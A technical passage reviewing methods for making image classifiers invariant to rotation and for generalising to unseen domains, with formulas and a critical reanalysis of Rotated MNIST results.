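Canonicalisation leaves the classifier as it is and standardises its input. A separate function $a$ estimates the image's angle, the program turns the image back by that amount, and an ordinary classifier $c$ labels the result:

$$f(x) = c\big(T_{-a(x)}\, x\big)$$

Here $T_\theta$ rotates an image by $\theta$. The result is invariant if the estimate turns with the image, meaning that $a(T_\theta x) = a(x) + \theta$. In that case,

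$$T_{-a(T_\theta x)}\, T_\theta x = T_{-a(x)-\theta}\, T_\theta x = T_{-a(x)}\, x$$

so the classifier receives the same picture whatever $\theta$ is. For example, if the estimate for a 4 is 10°, the estimate for the same 4 turned by 75° should be 85°, and both images end up in the same position. The 10° need not be the digit's true slant. An error that stays the same at every angle does not affect invariance, although the classifier's task is easier if different 4s end up at similar angles.

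The filter example contains a simple estimator of the angle. The highest score, 3, appears in the 0° row for the upright 7 and in the 90° row for the turned one, so the row with the highest score gives the angle to the nearest quarter turn. Symmetric shapes are a problem for any estimator. A perfectly round 0 looks the same at every angle, and changing a few pixels in a nearly round one can change the estimate greatly.

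Canonicalisation requires one angle estimate and one rotation per image. Averaging predictions over the orbit, the set of rotated copies of the image, requires a prediction for every copy. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) notes that the memory used by this averaging depends on the size of the orbit.

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, tested a related design, an autoencoder that encodes an image's content separately from its angle. They trained it on rotated digits from 0 to 4, then used its content encodings to match images of digits from 5 to 9. It recognised rotated copies of the new digits well. Perin and Deny's networks, which had no built-in treatment of rotation, did not extend this ability as readily to a new case. But each matching pair in the test was an image and a rotated copy of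 itself, so the test measured invariance directly and did not show that the model could match 7s written by different people.

### A constraint on disagreement

The designer can also train an ordinary network while limiting how much its answers change under $G$. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that returns a probability for each class. Robey and colleagues measure its disagreement in domain $e$ by

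$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}^e(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, f_\theta(G(x_j, e))\big)$$

For $d$ they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when they are identical. The *Lagrangian* combines the average loss $\hat R(\theta)$ with the requirement that each disagreement stay within the margin $\gamma$:

$$\hat\Lambda(\theta, \lambda) = \hat R(\theta) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{train}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{train}}} \lambda(e)\,\big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}^e(\theta) - \gamma\big]$$

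Each multiplier $\lambda(e) \ge 0$ sets how heavily disagreement in domain $e$ counts. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and adjusting the multipliers:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} \approx \arg\min_\theta \hat\Lambda\big(\theta, \lambda^{(t)}\big)$$

$$\lambda^{(t+1)}(e) = \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda^{(t)}(e) + \eta\,\big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}^e\big(\theta^{(t+1)}\big) - \gamma\big]\Big\}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multipliers change. With $\gamma = 0.025$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a disagreement of 0.125 raises the multiplier by 0.01 in one step, and the multiplier keeps rising until the disagreement falls to $\gamma$. If the disagreement then drops to 0.005, the multiplier shrinks by 0.002 per step and may reach zero, after which training minimises only the loss.

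In practice, Robey and colleagues take a single gradient step on the weights instead of minimising fully, and use one multiplier for all domains. They compare each training image with a version of it from a randomly chosen domain. For a known rotation, they turn the image by a random angle, which can be the hidden 75°. Their convergence theorem guarantees that enough small steps bring the Lagrangian's value close to the best achievable constrained loss. But it assumes every weight update comes close to a true minimum, which is hard to verify for a deep network.

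A network can meet the constraint and still change some of its answers. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.025 means that the probability the network gives to any set of classes shifts by at most about 11 percentage points on average. A shift of that size can change the answer for a digit whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities.

Robey and colleagues compared the constraint with simpler alternatives on ColoredMNIST, using a learned $G$ that recolours digits. Average accuracy over the three domains was 36.7% for plain ERM, 48.3% with augmentation, 58.1% with a fixed-weight penalty and 68.5% with the adjusted multiplier. The best possible result is 75%. The multiplier's advantage over the fixed penalty came from the domain where colour is most misleading (63.5% against 27.2%). In another domain, the fixed penalty did better (73.7% against 68.4%). The experiment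 is weak evidence about rotations, because $G$ was learned rather than known and the dataset does not satisfy the premises.

Adding a fixed penalty to augmentation reduced accuracy in a test with known rotations. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90°, leaving out the 9s to avoid confusion with 6s. Augmentation alone gave 94.0% accuracy, and a network with built-in invariance reached 94.6%. Augmentation with the penalty gave 87.9%.

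Moskalev and colleagues attribute the drop to networks reducing their disagreement between $x$ and $G(x, e)$ by becoming less sensitive to every change in the input, including the changes that distinguish one digit from another. Their proof covers a linear network and shows only that the penalty never increases the network's greatest sensitivity. Their measurements provide stronger evidence, because penalised networks were considerably less sensitive to input changes than augmented ones.

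The two experiments probably gave different results because the penalty had less left to correct in Moskalev and colleagues' experiment. The rotated digits in their test set had the same four orientations as the training digits, so augmentation had already solved most of the problem. In ColoredMNIST, any remaining reliance on colour lowered accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues also chose a penalty weight high enough to make the networks rely on nearly the same parts of a digit at every angle. A multiplier that falls once the constraint holds might have reduced accuracy less, but they did not test one.

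### Guarantees at a missing angle

Only equivariant layers and canonicalisation can guarantee the same answer for every possible image, including images unlike the training data.

| Method | Guarantee at an angle missing from the collected data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | None, even if the program generated that angle | More training; no extra cost at test time |
| Equivariant layers and pooling | Same answer, if the rotation belongs to the group | More maps and computation in every layer |
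| Canonicalisation | Same answer, if the angle estimate turns with the image | An angle estimate and a rotation for every image |
| Constraint | Small average disagreement on the training images, if training meets the constraint at that angle | Extra predictions in training; a margin to choose |

The designer can restrict augmentation and the constraint to rotations from 0° to 75°, which is an advantage over the other methods. Pooling over a group imposes invariance to every rotation in the group, as does canonicalisation with an estimator that follows every rotation.

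The guarantees for equivariant layers and canonicalisation also assume ideal rotations, and real networks can break them in several ways. One is *subsampling*, in which a layer skips positions to shrink its maps. Suppose a pooling layer takes the largest value in each 2 × 2 block of a 5 × 5 map. It covers the first four rows and columns and ignores the last ones. After a quarter turn, it ignores a different edge of the picture. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that quarter-turn equivariance is exact only if every layer satisfies

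$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0$$

where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ is the width of its filter or block, and $s$ is the number of pixels it moves at each step. Here $(5-2) \bmod 2 = 1$, so the condition fails. The 28 × 28 digits in DomainBed pass through two such pooling layers exactly, shrinking to 14 and then 7 pixels, but a third layer breaks the symmetry. The 16 × 16 digits of the original MNIST-r can be halved all the way down to a single pixel.

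A one-pixel change in image size can determine whether a network is invariant to rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a supposedly invariant network to tell an image from the same image turned by 90°. It did so perfectly with 32 × 32 images but could not tell them apart at 33 × 33. Training can also weaken equivariance when the task doesn't involve detecting rotations. In a network designed to be equivariant to 90° rotations and trained on ordinary photographs, the equivariance error in the last stage rose during training and ended higher than with random weights. Edixhoven and colleagues find that these approximately equivariant networks generalise significantly worse to unseen rotations than exactly equivariant ones.

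Image borders cause another problem, because a square image turned by 15° no longer fits its frame. The rotation cuts off the image's corners and leaves empty areas in the corners of the frame, which can reveal the angle. This matters little for digits on a black background, but more for photographs. Edixhoven and colleagues blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing. This hides the corner evidence of the angle but also removes about 21% of the image's area.

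For angles other than quarter turns, the program also has to estimate pixel values. Gerken and Kessel measured the effect using networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They applied 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced rotations to MNIST digits, which the networks had never seen, and counted how many versions the networks classified the same way as the unrotated digit. The count includes the unrotated digit, so a perfectly invariant model scores 4, 8 or 16.

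| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalisation | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |
| Augmentation, one network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |

The equivariant network and canonicalisation are exact for quarter turns but not for finer rotations, which Gerken and Kessel attribute to interpolation. With 16 rotations, canonicalisation did no better than a single network trained with augmentation. These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, because the classifier sorts clothing and a digit has no correct clothing label.

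A finite group also leaves gaps between its angles. The 16-rotation group has a member every 22.5°, so it contains 0° and 45° but none of the other four Rotated MNIST angles. A group with a member every 15° contains all six angles, but requires 24 maps per filter instead of four.

### Invariance beyond the training images

An augmented network may treat rotated digits consistently because it has learned about rotation in general, or because it has learned separately what digits look like at each angle. Moskalev and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They mapped which pixels most influenced each answer, rotated the maps back to a common orientation and compared them. For augmented networks, the maps for different orientations had an average similarity of 0.17, where 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit at every orientation. The network with built-in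 invariance scored 1.00.

Learned invariance of this kind may not carry over to new images. Moskalev and colleagues tested this by gradually blending their digit images into clothing images. Networks trained with augmentation lost their invariance rapidly, even after a slight change. Networks with built-in invariance stayed almost invariant throughout, as did those trained with a disagreement penalty, although the penalty had lowered accuracy on digits.

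*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reaches a milder conclusion from convolutional networks. It compares augmented networks with equivariant networks, whose layers include eight rotations, on images from outside the training distribution. The equivariant networks had more invariant internal features, but the difference was small compared with the gap between augmented and untrained networks. The paper concludes that learned invariance "mildly generalizes", and that equivariant networks may be safer where invariance is critical. Gerken and Kessel's results for single augmented networks are consistent with this. On unfamiliar digits, the networks' predictions changed for about 20% of the quarter turns, which is far from invariant but also far from random.

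Averaging the outputs of many networks trained with augmentation largely removes the problem. Gerken and Kessel prove that if the networks are infinitely wide and train on every rotation in a finite group, the average of their outputs over all random starting weights is exactly equivariant. This holds for any input, at any point in training, even though the individual networks are not equivariant. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extends the result to networks of finite width, to continuous groups such as all rotations, and to training with randomly sampled rotations.

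The proof relies on the fact that turning an image by 90° has the same effect on the output as turning all the network's filters by −90°. With suitable random starting weights, a network and the copies of it with rotated filters are equally likely. Training on augmented data keeps them equally likely, because rotating the augmented dataset leaves it unchanged. Averaging over all networks therefore cancels their individual biases towards particular orientations.

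The theorem of Nordenfors and Flinth requires the starting weights to have a symmetric distribution, as ordinary Gaussian weights do. It also requires the architecture to allow the rotated version of every network it allows. Square filters satisfy this for quarter turns, but a filter with an irregular outline may not. The theorem also assumes that augmentation samples the whole group evenly, so it does not cover augmentation restricted to the benchmark's 75° arc, and it does not hold exactly for interpolated rotations. It guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since the average of the networks is equivariant even before they have learned anything.

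A finite number of networks can only approximate the average. The 100 networks in Gerken and Kessel's experiment matched the equivariant network at 8 and 16 rotations, within the statistical uncertainty, but they took 100 training runs. On images of human tissue, even the average of five networks was more invariant than the individual networks. For groups too large to sample completely, Gerken and Kessel show that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between a rotation and the nearest sampled one. With 16 sampled angles, more than 90% of random rotations left the averaged prediction unchanged.

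### Augmentation and architecture at larger scale

Even if an equivariant network does better on a small dataset, an ordinary one might catch up given more data or computation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. Both models predicted how rigid objects move and collide. The symmetry is exact because the simulation rotates the direction of gravity along with the objects.

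When training compute was fixed and the amount of distinct data varied, the equivariant transformer made better use of small datasets than the ordinary one. Augmentation largely closed this gap, given enough passes through the data. But when data were practically unlimited and only compute varied, the equivariant transformer had lower error at every compute level from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and its advantage stayed at a similar factor throughout.

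The equivariant model performed better even though each of its weights required about ten times as many operations per piece of data, so on the same budget it had to be smaller or train for less time. However, the budgets count theoretical operations, and Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. They also report that their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so a comparison by hours of training could favour the ordinary transformer.

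Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, compared architectures on molecules, three-dimensional shapes and human motion. They built one convolutional design with adjustable constraints, so the models differed almost only in their built-in symmetry. Models equivariant to rotations and shifts outperformed models equivariant only to shifts when the symmetry suited the task. Widening the networks improved both kinds but did not fully close the gap. Tracking orientations in three dimensions takes a lot of memory, because a network that stores $C$ numbers at each of $P$ points has to store them for each of $O$ orientations, or $P \times O \times C$ in total.

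Some prominent systems have nonetheless dropped equivariant layers. The 2024 version of the protein-structure model AlphaFold uses augmentation instead, as both studies mention. Vadgama and colleagues also cite work in materials science where very large ordinary networks match or beat equivariant ones. They argue that such conflicting results are hard to interpret because the competing models usually differ in much more than symmetry.

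## Using only the order, position or pairing of domains

A designer without a formula for $G(x, e)$ may still know which domain each image came from, where the domains lie on a scale, or which images show the same digit. Methods that use this weaker knowledge have to learn from the training domains how an image changes with the domain. They can do this fairly well for angles between the training angles, but they have much less information about angles outside that range.

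### CrossGrad

Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, create extra training images by altering each image so that it looks less like its own domain. Their method, CrossGrad, receives each image $x$ with its label $y$ and the name $d$ of its domain. It trains a label classifier with loss $J_l$ and a domain classifier with loss $J_d$. Each training step goes as follows:

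1. Alter the image to confuse the domain classifier: $x_d = x + \epsilon\, \nabla_x J_d(x, d)$.
2. Separately, alter the image to confuse the label classifier: $x_l = x + \epsilon'\, \nabla_x J_l(x, y)$.
3. Train the label classifier on $x$ and $x_d$, both with label $y$.
4. Train the domain classifier on $x$ and $x_l$, both with domain $d$.

The gradient $\nabla_x J_d$ gives the direction in which small pixel changes increase the domain loss fastest. Step 4 trains the domain classifier to be insensitive to changes that affect the digit's identity, so the changes made in step 1 are less likely to turn a 3 into an 8.

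The domain classifier also summarises each image as a list of domain features, which the label classifier takes as an extra input. CrossGrad assumes that domains differ in continuous features, such as slant, and that the training domains together cover the values found in the test domains.

Suppose 45° is the hidden angle. An image from the 30° domain can look less like that domain by looking more like the 60° domain, and a small step in that direction may give it features typical of 45°. Shankar and colleagues found some evidence for this when they plotted the domain features of images at 30°, 45° and 60°. The 45° images lay between the others, although the network had received only names for the domains. Altered 45° images spread towards both neighbours.

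When the hidden angle is at either end of the range, the same mechanism moves images away from it. With 75° hidden, the domain classifier can assign a 60° image only to 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, so increasing its loss makes the image look like one at a smaller angle. Shankar and colleagues give this explanation for why other methods beat CrossGrad only at 0° and 75°. They also tested CrossGrad on spoken commands, treating each speaker as a domain. It improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with 40 training speakers but lowered it by 0.4 points with 1,000, when there were few gaps between speakers left to fill.

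### DIVA

*DIVA* is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It has three encoders, which produce separate lists: $z_d$ for the domain, $z_y$ for the digit and $z_x$ for everything else, such as stroke thickness. A single decoder rebuilds the image from all three. Training maximises

$$\begin{aligned} &\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z_d, z_x, z_y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_d \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_d \mid d)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_x \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_x)\big) \\ &\quad - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_y \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_y \mid y)\big) + \alpha_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(d \mid z_d)\big] + \alpha_y\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid z_y)\big] \end{aligned}$$

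The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The three Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences pull $z_d$ towards a distribution for its domain, $z_y$ towards a distribution for its digit and $z_x$ towards a fixed Gaussian. The last two terms reward $z_d$ for predicting the domain and $z_y$ for predicting the digit. The weights $\beta$, $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_y$ set the relative importance of the terms.

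*DIVA* classifies a new image using only the encoder for $z_y$ and the small classifier attached to it. It assumes that an encoder that learns to leave rotation out of $z_y$ at the training angles will also leave it out at a new angle, but the training objective does not enforce this at 75°.

The separation is also imperfect at the training angles. In a version with two numbers per list, $z_y$ formed ten clusters, one per digit, and $z_d$ formed five, one per domain. But $z_x$, which should have held only the remaining variation, was also correlated with the rotation angle.

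### Neither method receives the angle

In *Respecting Domain Relations*, Wang and colleagues list CrossGrad (which they call "LG") and DIVA as methods that use prior knowledge of the domains. They say CrossGrad assumes a continuous space of domains with a specific order, and that DIVA's decoder can simulate unseen domains, especially ordered ones.

But neither method receives the order or the angles. Both treat the domain as a category, and DIVA's domain classifier has five outputs, one for each training domain. Renaming the domains A to E in random order would not change how either method trains. DIVA's decoder can redraw a digit in another training domain, but the classifier does not train on redrawn digits. CrossGrad does assume that the domains vary continuously, which is much weaker than assuming that they differ by 15° rotations.

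The "LG" row in Wang and colleagues' results also mixes results from two methods. Its six accuracies match those Shankar and colleagues report for LabelGrad, a comparison method that alters images using only the label loss, without domain information. But its average, 95.3%, is CrossGrad's, and *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) lists the two methods separately. The row is therefore poor evidence that knowing how domains relate helps.

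The angles influenced DIVA indirectly, through the choice of its settings. Its developers chose them by training on 0° to 45° and testing on 60°, which favours settings that extrapolate well. Setting up that test deliberately requires knowing the order of the domains.

### Matching examples across domains

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, use pairs of images that show the same object in different domains, such as one handwritten 4 at two angles. They assume that an object has some features that determine its label and stay the same in every domain, and that changing the domain affects only its other features. If $\Phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of an image and $h$ is the classifier that uses it, training minimises

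$$\sum_{d} L_d\big(h(\Phi(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs } (j,k)} \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x_j), \Phi(x_k)\big)$$

Here $L_d$ is the classification loss in domain $d$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the two images in a pair must agree. The agreement term resembles Robey and colleagues' constraint on disagreement, but it compares internal representations instead of predictions, and the pairs come from the data instead of from $G$.

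Many earlier methods only require the representations of each class to have the same distribution in every domain. Mahajan and colleagues show with a small example why this can fail. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. The label is positive if $x_c \ge 0$, and the shift $\alpha$ is 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 0 in the test domain.

| Domain | $\alpha$ | $x_1$ for negatives | $x_1$ for positives |
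|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test domain | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution in every training domain, and the rule "positive if $x_1 \ge 1.5$" has 100% accuracy in these domains. In the test domain, the rule correctly classifies only 25% of the positives, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

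Pairing views of the same object across domains shows that $x_1$ changes with the domain. An object with $x_c = 1.5$ has $x_1 = 2.5$ in training domain 1 and $x_1 = 3.5$ in training domain 2, so a representation based on $x_1$ incurs a penalty. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is 1.5 in both training domains, and its sign gives the correct class in every domain.

When the pairs are unknown, Mahajan and colleagues estimate them with MatchDG, which needs only labels and domain names. It starts by randomly pairing images that have the same label but come from different domains. It then trains a representation that brings paired images together and pushes images with different labels apart, periodically re-pairing each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain. Once this process settles, MatchDG trains the classifier with the penalty above. The method assumes the features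 that determine the label are more similar within a class than between classes. On rotated digits, about 29% of its matches were true pairs, compared with 16% when matching used an ordinary network's representation.

Wang and colleagues obtained worse results with true pairs than without them. They trained networks with an alignment term that favours similar predictions for images of the same class, using batches with one image per class from each of five training domains. Average accuracy was 64.2% when the five images of a class were copies of one original image, and 86.8% when they came from different originals. They attribute this to overfitting, because predictions for copies of the same image were already similar. But without the alignment term, the networks in this experiment averaged under 59%, whereas the same baseline reached 95.5% in their main comparison. Mahajan and colleagues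 give stronger evidence that true pairs help. With five training angles, their networks reached over 90%, and accuracy rose with the share of true pairs among the matches.

### A numerical index for each domain

Wang, He and Katabi (2020), in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, use a number $u$ for each domain, such as a patient's age or a rotation angle. Their method, CIDA, trains three networks. An encoder $E$ turns the image into a representation, a predictor $F$ uses the representation to predict the label, and a discriminator $D$ tries to recover $u$ from it. The encoder tries to make the discriminator fail:

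$$\min_{E,F}\, \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[L_p\big(F(E(x,u)),\, y\big)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(D(E(x,u)) - u\big)^2\big]$$

$L_p$ is the prediction loss, which can be computed only on labelled source domains. The squared error uses the distances between domains. Guessing 60° for an image at 75° gives an error of $15^2 = 225$, while guessing 0° gives $75^2 = 5{,}625$. A discriminator that treated the angles as categories would count both guesses as equally wrong.

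At the optimum, the average index is the same for every representation, but the representation can still contain information about the domain. Suppose 0°, 45° and 90° are equally common, and the encoder produces A for every image at 45° and B for every other image. The average angle is 45° for both A and B, so the discriminator's best prediction is always 45°. Wang, He and Katabi therefore also propose a discriminator that predicts the variance of $u$. The variance is 0 for A and 2,025 for B, so this discriminator can distinguish them.

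They prove that a representation can be made uninformative about $u$ without losing any information about the label, if $u$ and the label are independent. Rotated MNIST meets this condition because each domain has the same mix of digits. The condition fails for a disease that becomes more common with age, since a representation that predicts the disease well also contains information about the patient's age.

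CIDA is a domain adaptation method, so for a hidden 75° domain it needs unlabelled images at 75° and their domain index during training. Without them, it can align only the training domains and has to rely on the encoder behaving similarly at 75°.

### Moving a classifier's weights from one domain to another

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Domain Generalization*, need no images from the unseen domain. Each domain has a descriptor $z$, a list of one or more numbers such as a scale and an angle. Their method learns from the training domains how a classifier's weights $\theta(z)$ change with $z$, then computes the weights for the unseen domain from its descriptor alone.

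They assume that the relation between inputs and labels changes smoothly with $z$, and argue that $\theta(z)$ then traces a smooth surface in the space of possible weights. The proof relies on this relation uniquely determining the weights. This is not strictly true of neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the function. The method therefore also depends on whether training produces compatible weights for neighbouring domains.

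To move from descriptor $z_i$ to $z_j$, it multiplies the weights by a matrix exponential:

$$\theta(z_j) = \exp\big((z_j - z_i)\,V(z_i)\big)\,\theta(z_i), \qquad \exp(M) = I + M + \tfrac{1}{2}M^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}M^3 + \dots$$

A neural network produces the matrix $V$, which describes how the weights begin to change as $z$ increases.

A linear classifier in the plane gives an exact example. Suppose that in the base domain, points to the right of the vertical axis are positive. The classifier computes $w \cdot x$ and answers "positive" if the result is above zero, with weights $w(0) = (1, 0)$. In domain $e$, all the points turn by $e$ degrees and keep their labels. Turning a point back and applying the base classifier gives

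$$w(0) \cdot R(-e)x = \big(R(e)\,w(0)\big) \cdot x$$

so the right weights for domain $e$ are $w(e) = R(e)\,w(0)$. The weights rotate with the data. This rotation is a matrix exponential, since

$$R(e) = \exp(eV), \qquad V = \frac{\pi}{180}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

At 60°, the weights are $(0.50,\ 0.87)$. Multiplying them by $\exp(15V) = R(15°)$ gives $(0.26,\ 0.97)$, the correct weights for 75°, without any data from that domain.

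Nobody has to supply $V$ in this example. The weights at 0°, 15° and 30° determine the matrix $M$ that carries each to the next, which is a rotation by 15°. However, a rotation by 375° has the same effect, so a $V$ that turns the weights 25 times as fast fits every training domain equally well. It also gives the correct weights at 75°, but at 7.5° it turns them by 187.5° instead of 7.5°, so the classifier gets every label wrong. Only the assumption that weights change slowly between neighbouring domains rules out this faster $V$.

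The full method, the *Neural Lie Transport Operator*, compresses a network's weights into a shorter list, applies one matrix exponential for each number in the descriptor, and expands the result back into weights. For a new domain, it starts from the training domain with the nearest descriptor. Cai and colleagues want moves to combine consistently, so that going from 0° to 30° and then to 75° has the same effect as going directly from 0° to 75°. This holds in the plane because $V$ is constant, but the formula alone does not guarantee it when $V$ varies with the starting point.

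A designer who knows only the order of the domains could still apply $M$ once more to the last set of weights, but this assumes equal steps. If the domain after 60° is at 61° instead of 75°, applying $M$ turns the weights 14° too far. Some methods for data collected over time similarly use transition matrices or recurrent networks to model how domains change.

### Classifiers that ignore the domain parameter and classifiers that use it

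Unlike an invariant classifier $f(x)$, a parameter-dependent classifier $f(x, e)$ can give different answers to the same input in different domains. The methods differ in how they use the domain and in what they need from the test domain.

| Method | Information about training domains | Needs from the unseen domain | Use of the domain in classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGrad | Domain names | Nothing | Uses features estimated from the image |
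| DIVA | Domain names | Nothing | None |
| Matching, known pairs | Images of the same object | Nothing | None |
| MatchDG | Domain names | Nothing | None |
| CIDA | Numerical index | Unlabelled images and their index, during training | Encoder may receive the index |
| Neural Lie transport | Descriptor | Descriptor | Computes new weights |

An invariant classifier is appropriate when the input alone determines the label, as it does for digits within the benchmark's 75° range of rotations. It is also the only option when the angle is unknown at test time.

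In the plane example, the input alone does not determine the label, because the same point can be positive at 0° and negative at 75°. If points are equally common in every direction, the labels in these two domains conflict for 75/180 of them, or about 42%. Any classifier that ignores the angle must be wrong on at least 21% of points in one of the domains. Premises 1 and 2 hold here, since the points only rotate and keep their labels, but no invariant classifier is accurate, while one that uses the angle can classify every point correctly.

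Cai and colleagues tested a similar case, with two crescent-shaped classes that rotate and change size. ERM, which ignored the descriptor, had an error of 34.7%. Adding the descriptor as an extra input reduced this to 13.1%, and transporting the weights reduced it to 3.2%. On digits that varied in rotation, colour and occlusion, adding the descriptor made almost no difference (31.7% against 31.8%), while transport reduced the error to 9.5%. So an ordinary network may not learn to use the descriptor even when it is useful.

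A parameter-dependent classifier needs the correct parameter at test time. In the plane, applying the weights for 60° to data at 75° mislabels 15/180 of the points, or about 8%. Noisy or incomplete descriptors cause the same kind of error. If the designer knows both $G$ and the angle of each test image, they can rotate the image back and use a classifier for upright images instead of learning $\theta(z)$.

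### Smoothness between and beyond the training domains

Smoothness constrains a domain between two training domains more tightly than one beyond them. Suppose each weight follows a curve whose second derivative is at most $C$ in size, and the domains are $h$ degrees apart. Averaging the weights of two neighbours estimates a weight in the domain between them with an error of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C h^2$$

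Extending a straight line through the last two domains by $k$ further steps has an error of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k(k+1)\,C h^2$$

The limit is therefore twice as large one step beyond the training range as between two neighbours, and 42 times as large six steps beyond it.

In the plane, averaging the weights for 45° and 75° gives weights that point at exactly 60°. A straight line through the weights for 45° and 60° gives weights for 75° that point at about 74°, which mislabels only 0.5% of points. Extended to 150°, the same line gives weights that point at about 112° and mislabels 21% of points. Assuming that the weights change smoothly is therefore enough for a short extrapolation, but a long one requires the correct form of change. The matrix exponential is still exact at 150° because the weights rotate at a constant rate, as it assumes.

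The experiments of Cai and colleagues provide little evidence about extrapolation to domains far from the training domains. The researchers trained on 50 randomly chosen domains and tested on others that varied in the same ways, so most test domains had training domains nearby.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this more directly. They rotated digits from 0° to 90° in steps of 15° and tested on 0° and 90° together. The method with true pairs reached 96.0% when trained on all five angles in between, 89.7% with only 30°, 45° and 60°, and 80.4% with only 30° and 45°. ERM fell further, from 93.0% to 76.2% and then 59.7%. Removing training angles also reduced the amount and variety of training data, so distance may not account for the whole decline. Removing the 60° domain from training also lowered DIVA's accuracy at 75°, from about 93% to 74%. Removing the 30° labels and images from supervised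 training instead left accuracy at about 93%, even though the model again had four training angles.

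## What the rotated-digit experiments show

On Rotated MNIST, the methods that researchers say use prior knowledge of the domains beat pooled training by at most 1.7 percentage points. Pooled training itself improves by more than that with more handwritten digits and a different network. Neither gain measures how much knowing the rotation helps, because none of these methods receives the rotation formula.

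### Scores on the usual version

Wang and colleagues sort published methods by whether they use prior knowledge. CrossGrad (95.3%) and DIVA (97.2%) use it. Without it, pooled training averages 95.5%, and their own method, which penalises dissimilar predictions for images of the same class, averages 96.0%. They conclude that a method without prior knowledge can compete with methods that use it.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on each hidden angle. The LabelGrad and CrossGrad rows use the scores that Shankar and colleagues published, because Wang and colleagues' table mixes the two methods. The last row comes from DomainBed, which uses far more digits.

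| Method | 0° | 15° to 60°, average | 75° | All six, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelGrad | 89.7 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 95.2 |
| CrossGrad | 88.3 | 98.0 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| DIVA | 93.5 | 99.2 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
| Pooled training | 89.9 | 98.0 | 91.1 | 95.5 |
| Pooled training with the penalty | 90.3 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.0 |
| Pooled training in DomainBed | 95.9 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Every method does worse at the end angles than at the inner ones, by about 3 to 8 points.

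Comparing LabelGrad with CrossGrad is the cleanest test of whether domain information helps, because the same researchers ran both and the main difference is that CrossGrad also uses the domain names. With the names, accuracy is 0.6 points higher at the inner angles and 1.1 points lower at the ends, so the average barely changes. Even these differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 test images, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points near 98% and about 0.9 points near 90%.

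DIVA's lead over pooled training is larger, but part of it comes from pooled training's unusually low score at 45°. Pooled training scores 95.1% there, against 99.0% at 30° and 98.6% at 60°. The 45° domain has training neighbours on both sides, so it should be no harder than the other two. Three older methods in the table of Wang and colleagues show a larger dip at 45°. One of them, CCSA, falls from 94.6% at 30° to 82.9% at 45°. CrossGrad and DIVA show no such dip. One possible cause is that the research groups used different copies of the dataset. If pooled training matched DIVA's 99.2% at 45°, its average would be 96.2% and DIVA's lead would shrink from 1.7 points to 1.0.

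Most of DIVA's remaining lead comes from the end angles, where it is ahead by 3.6 points at 0° and 1.9 points at 75°. Knowing the rotation should help most at these angles, but DIVA receives only domain names. Its lead is therefore evidence for its way of separating domain from digit, or for its network and settings, and not for the value of knowing the angles.

The penalty's half-point gain over pooled training is also hard to interpret. A third of it comes from 45°. At the two end angles, the gains are 0.5 and 0.1 points, which are smaller than the run-to-run standard deviations of the scores with the penalty, 0.9 and 0.7 points.

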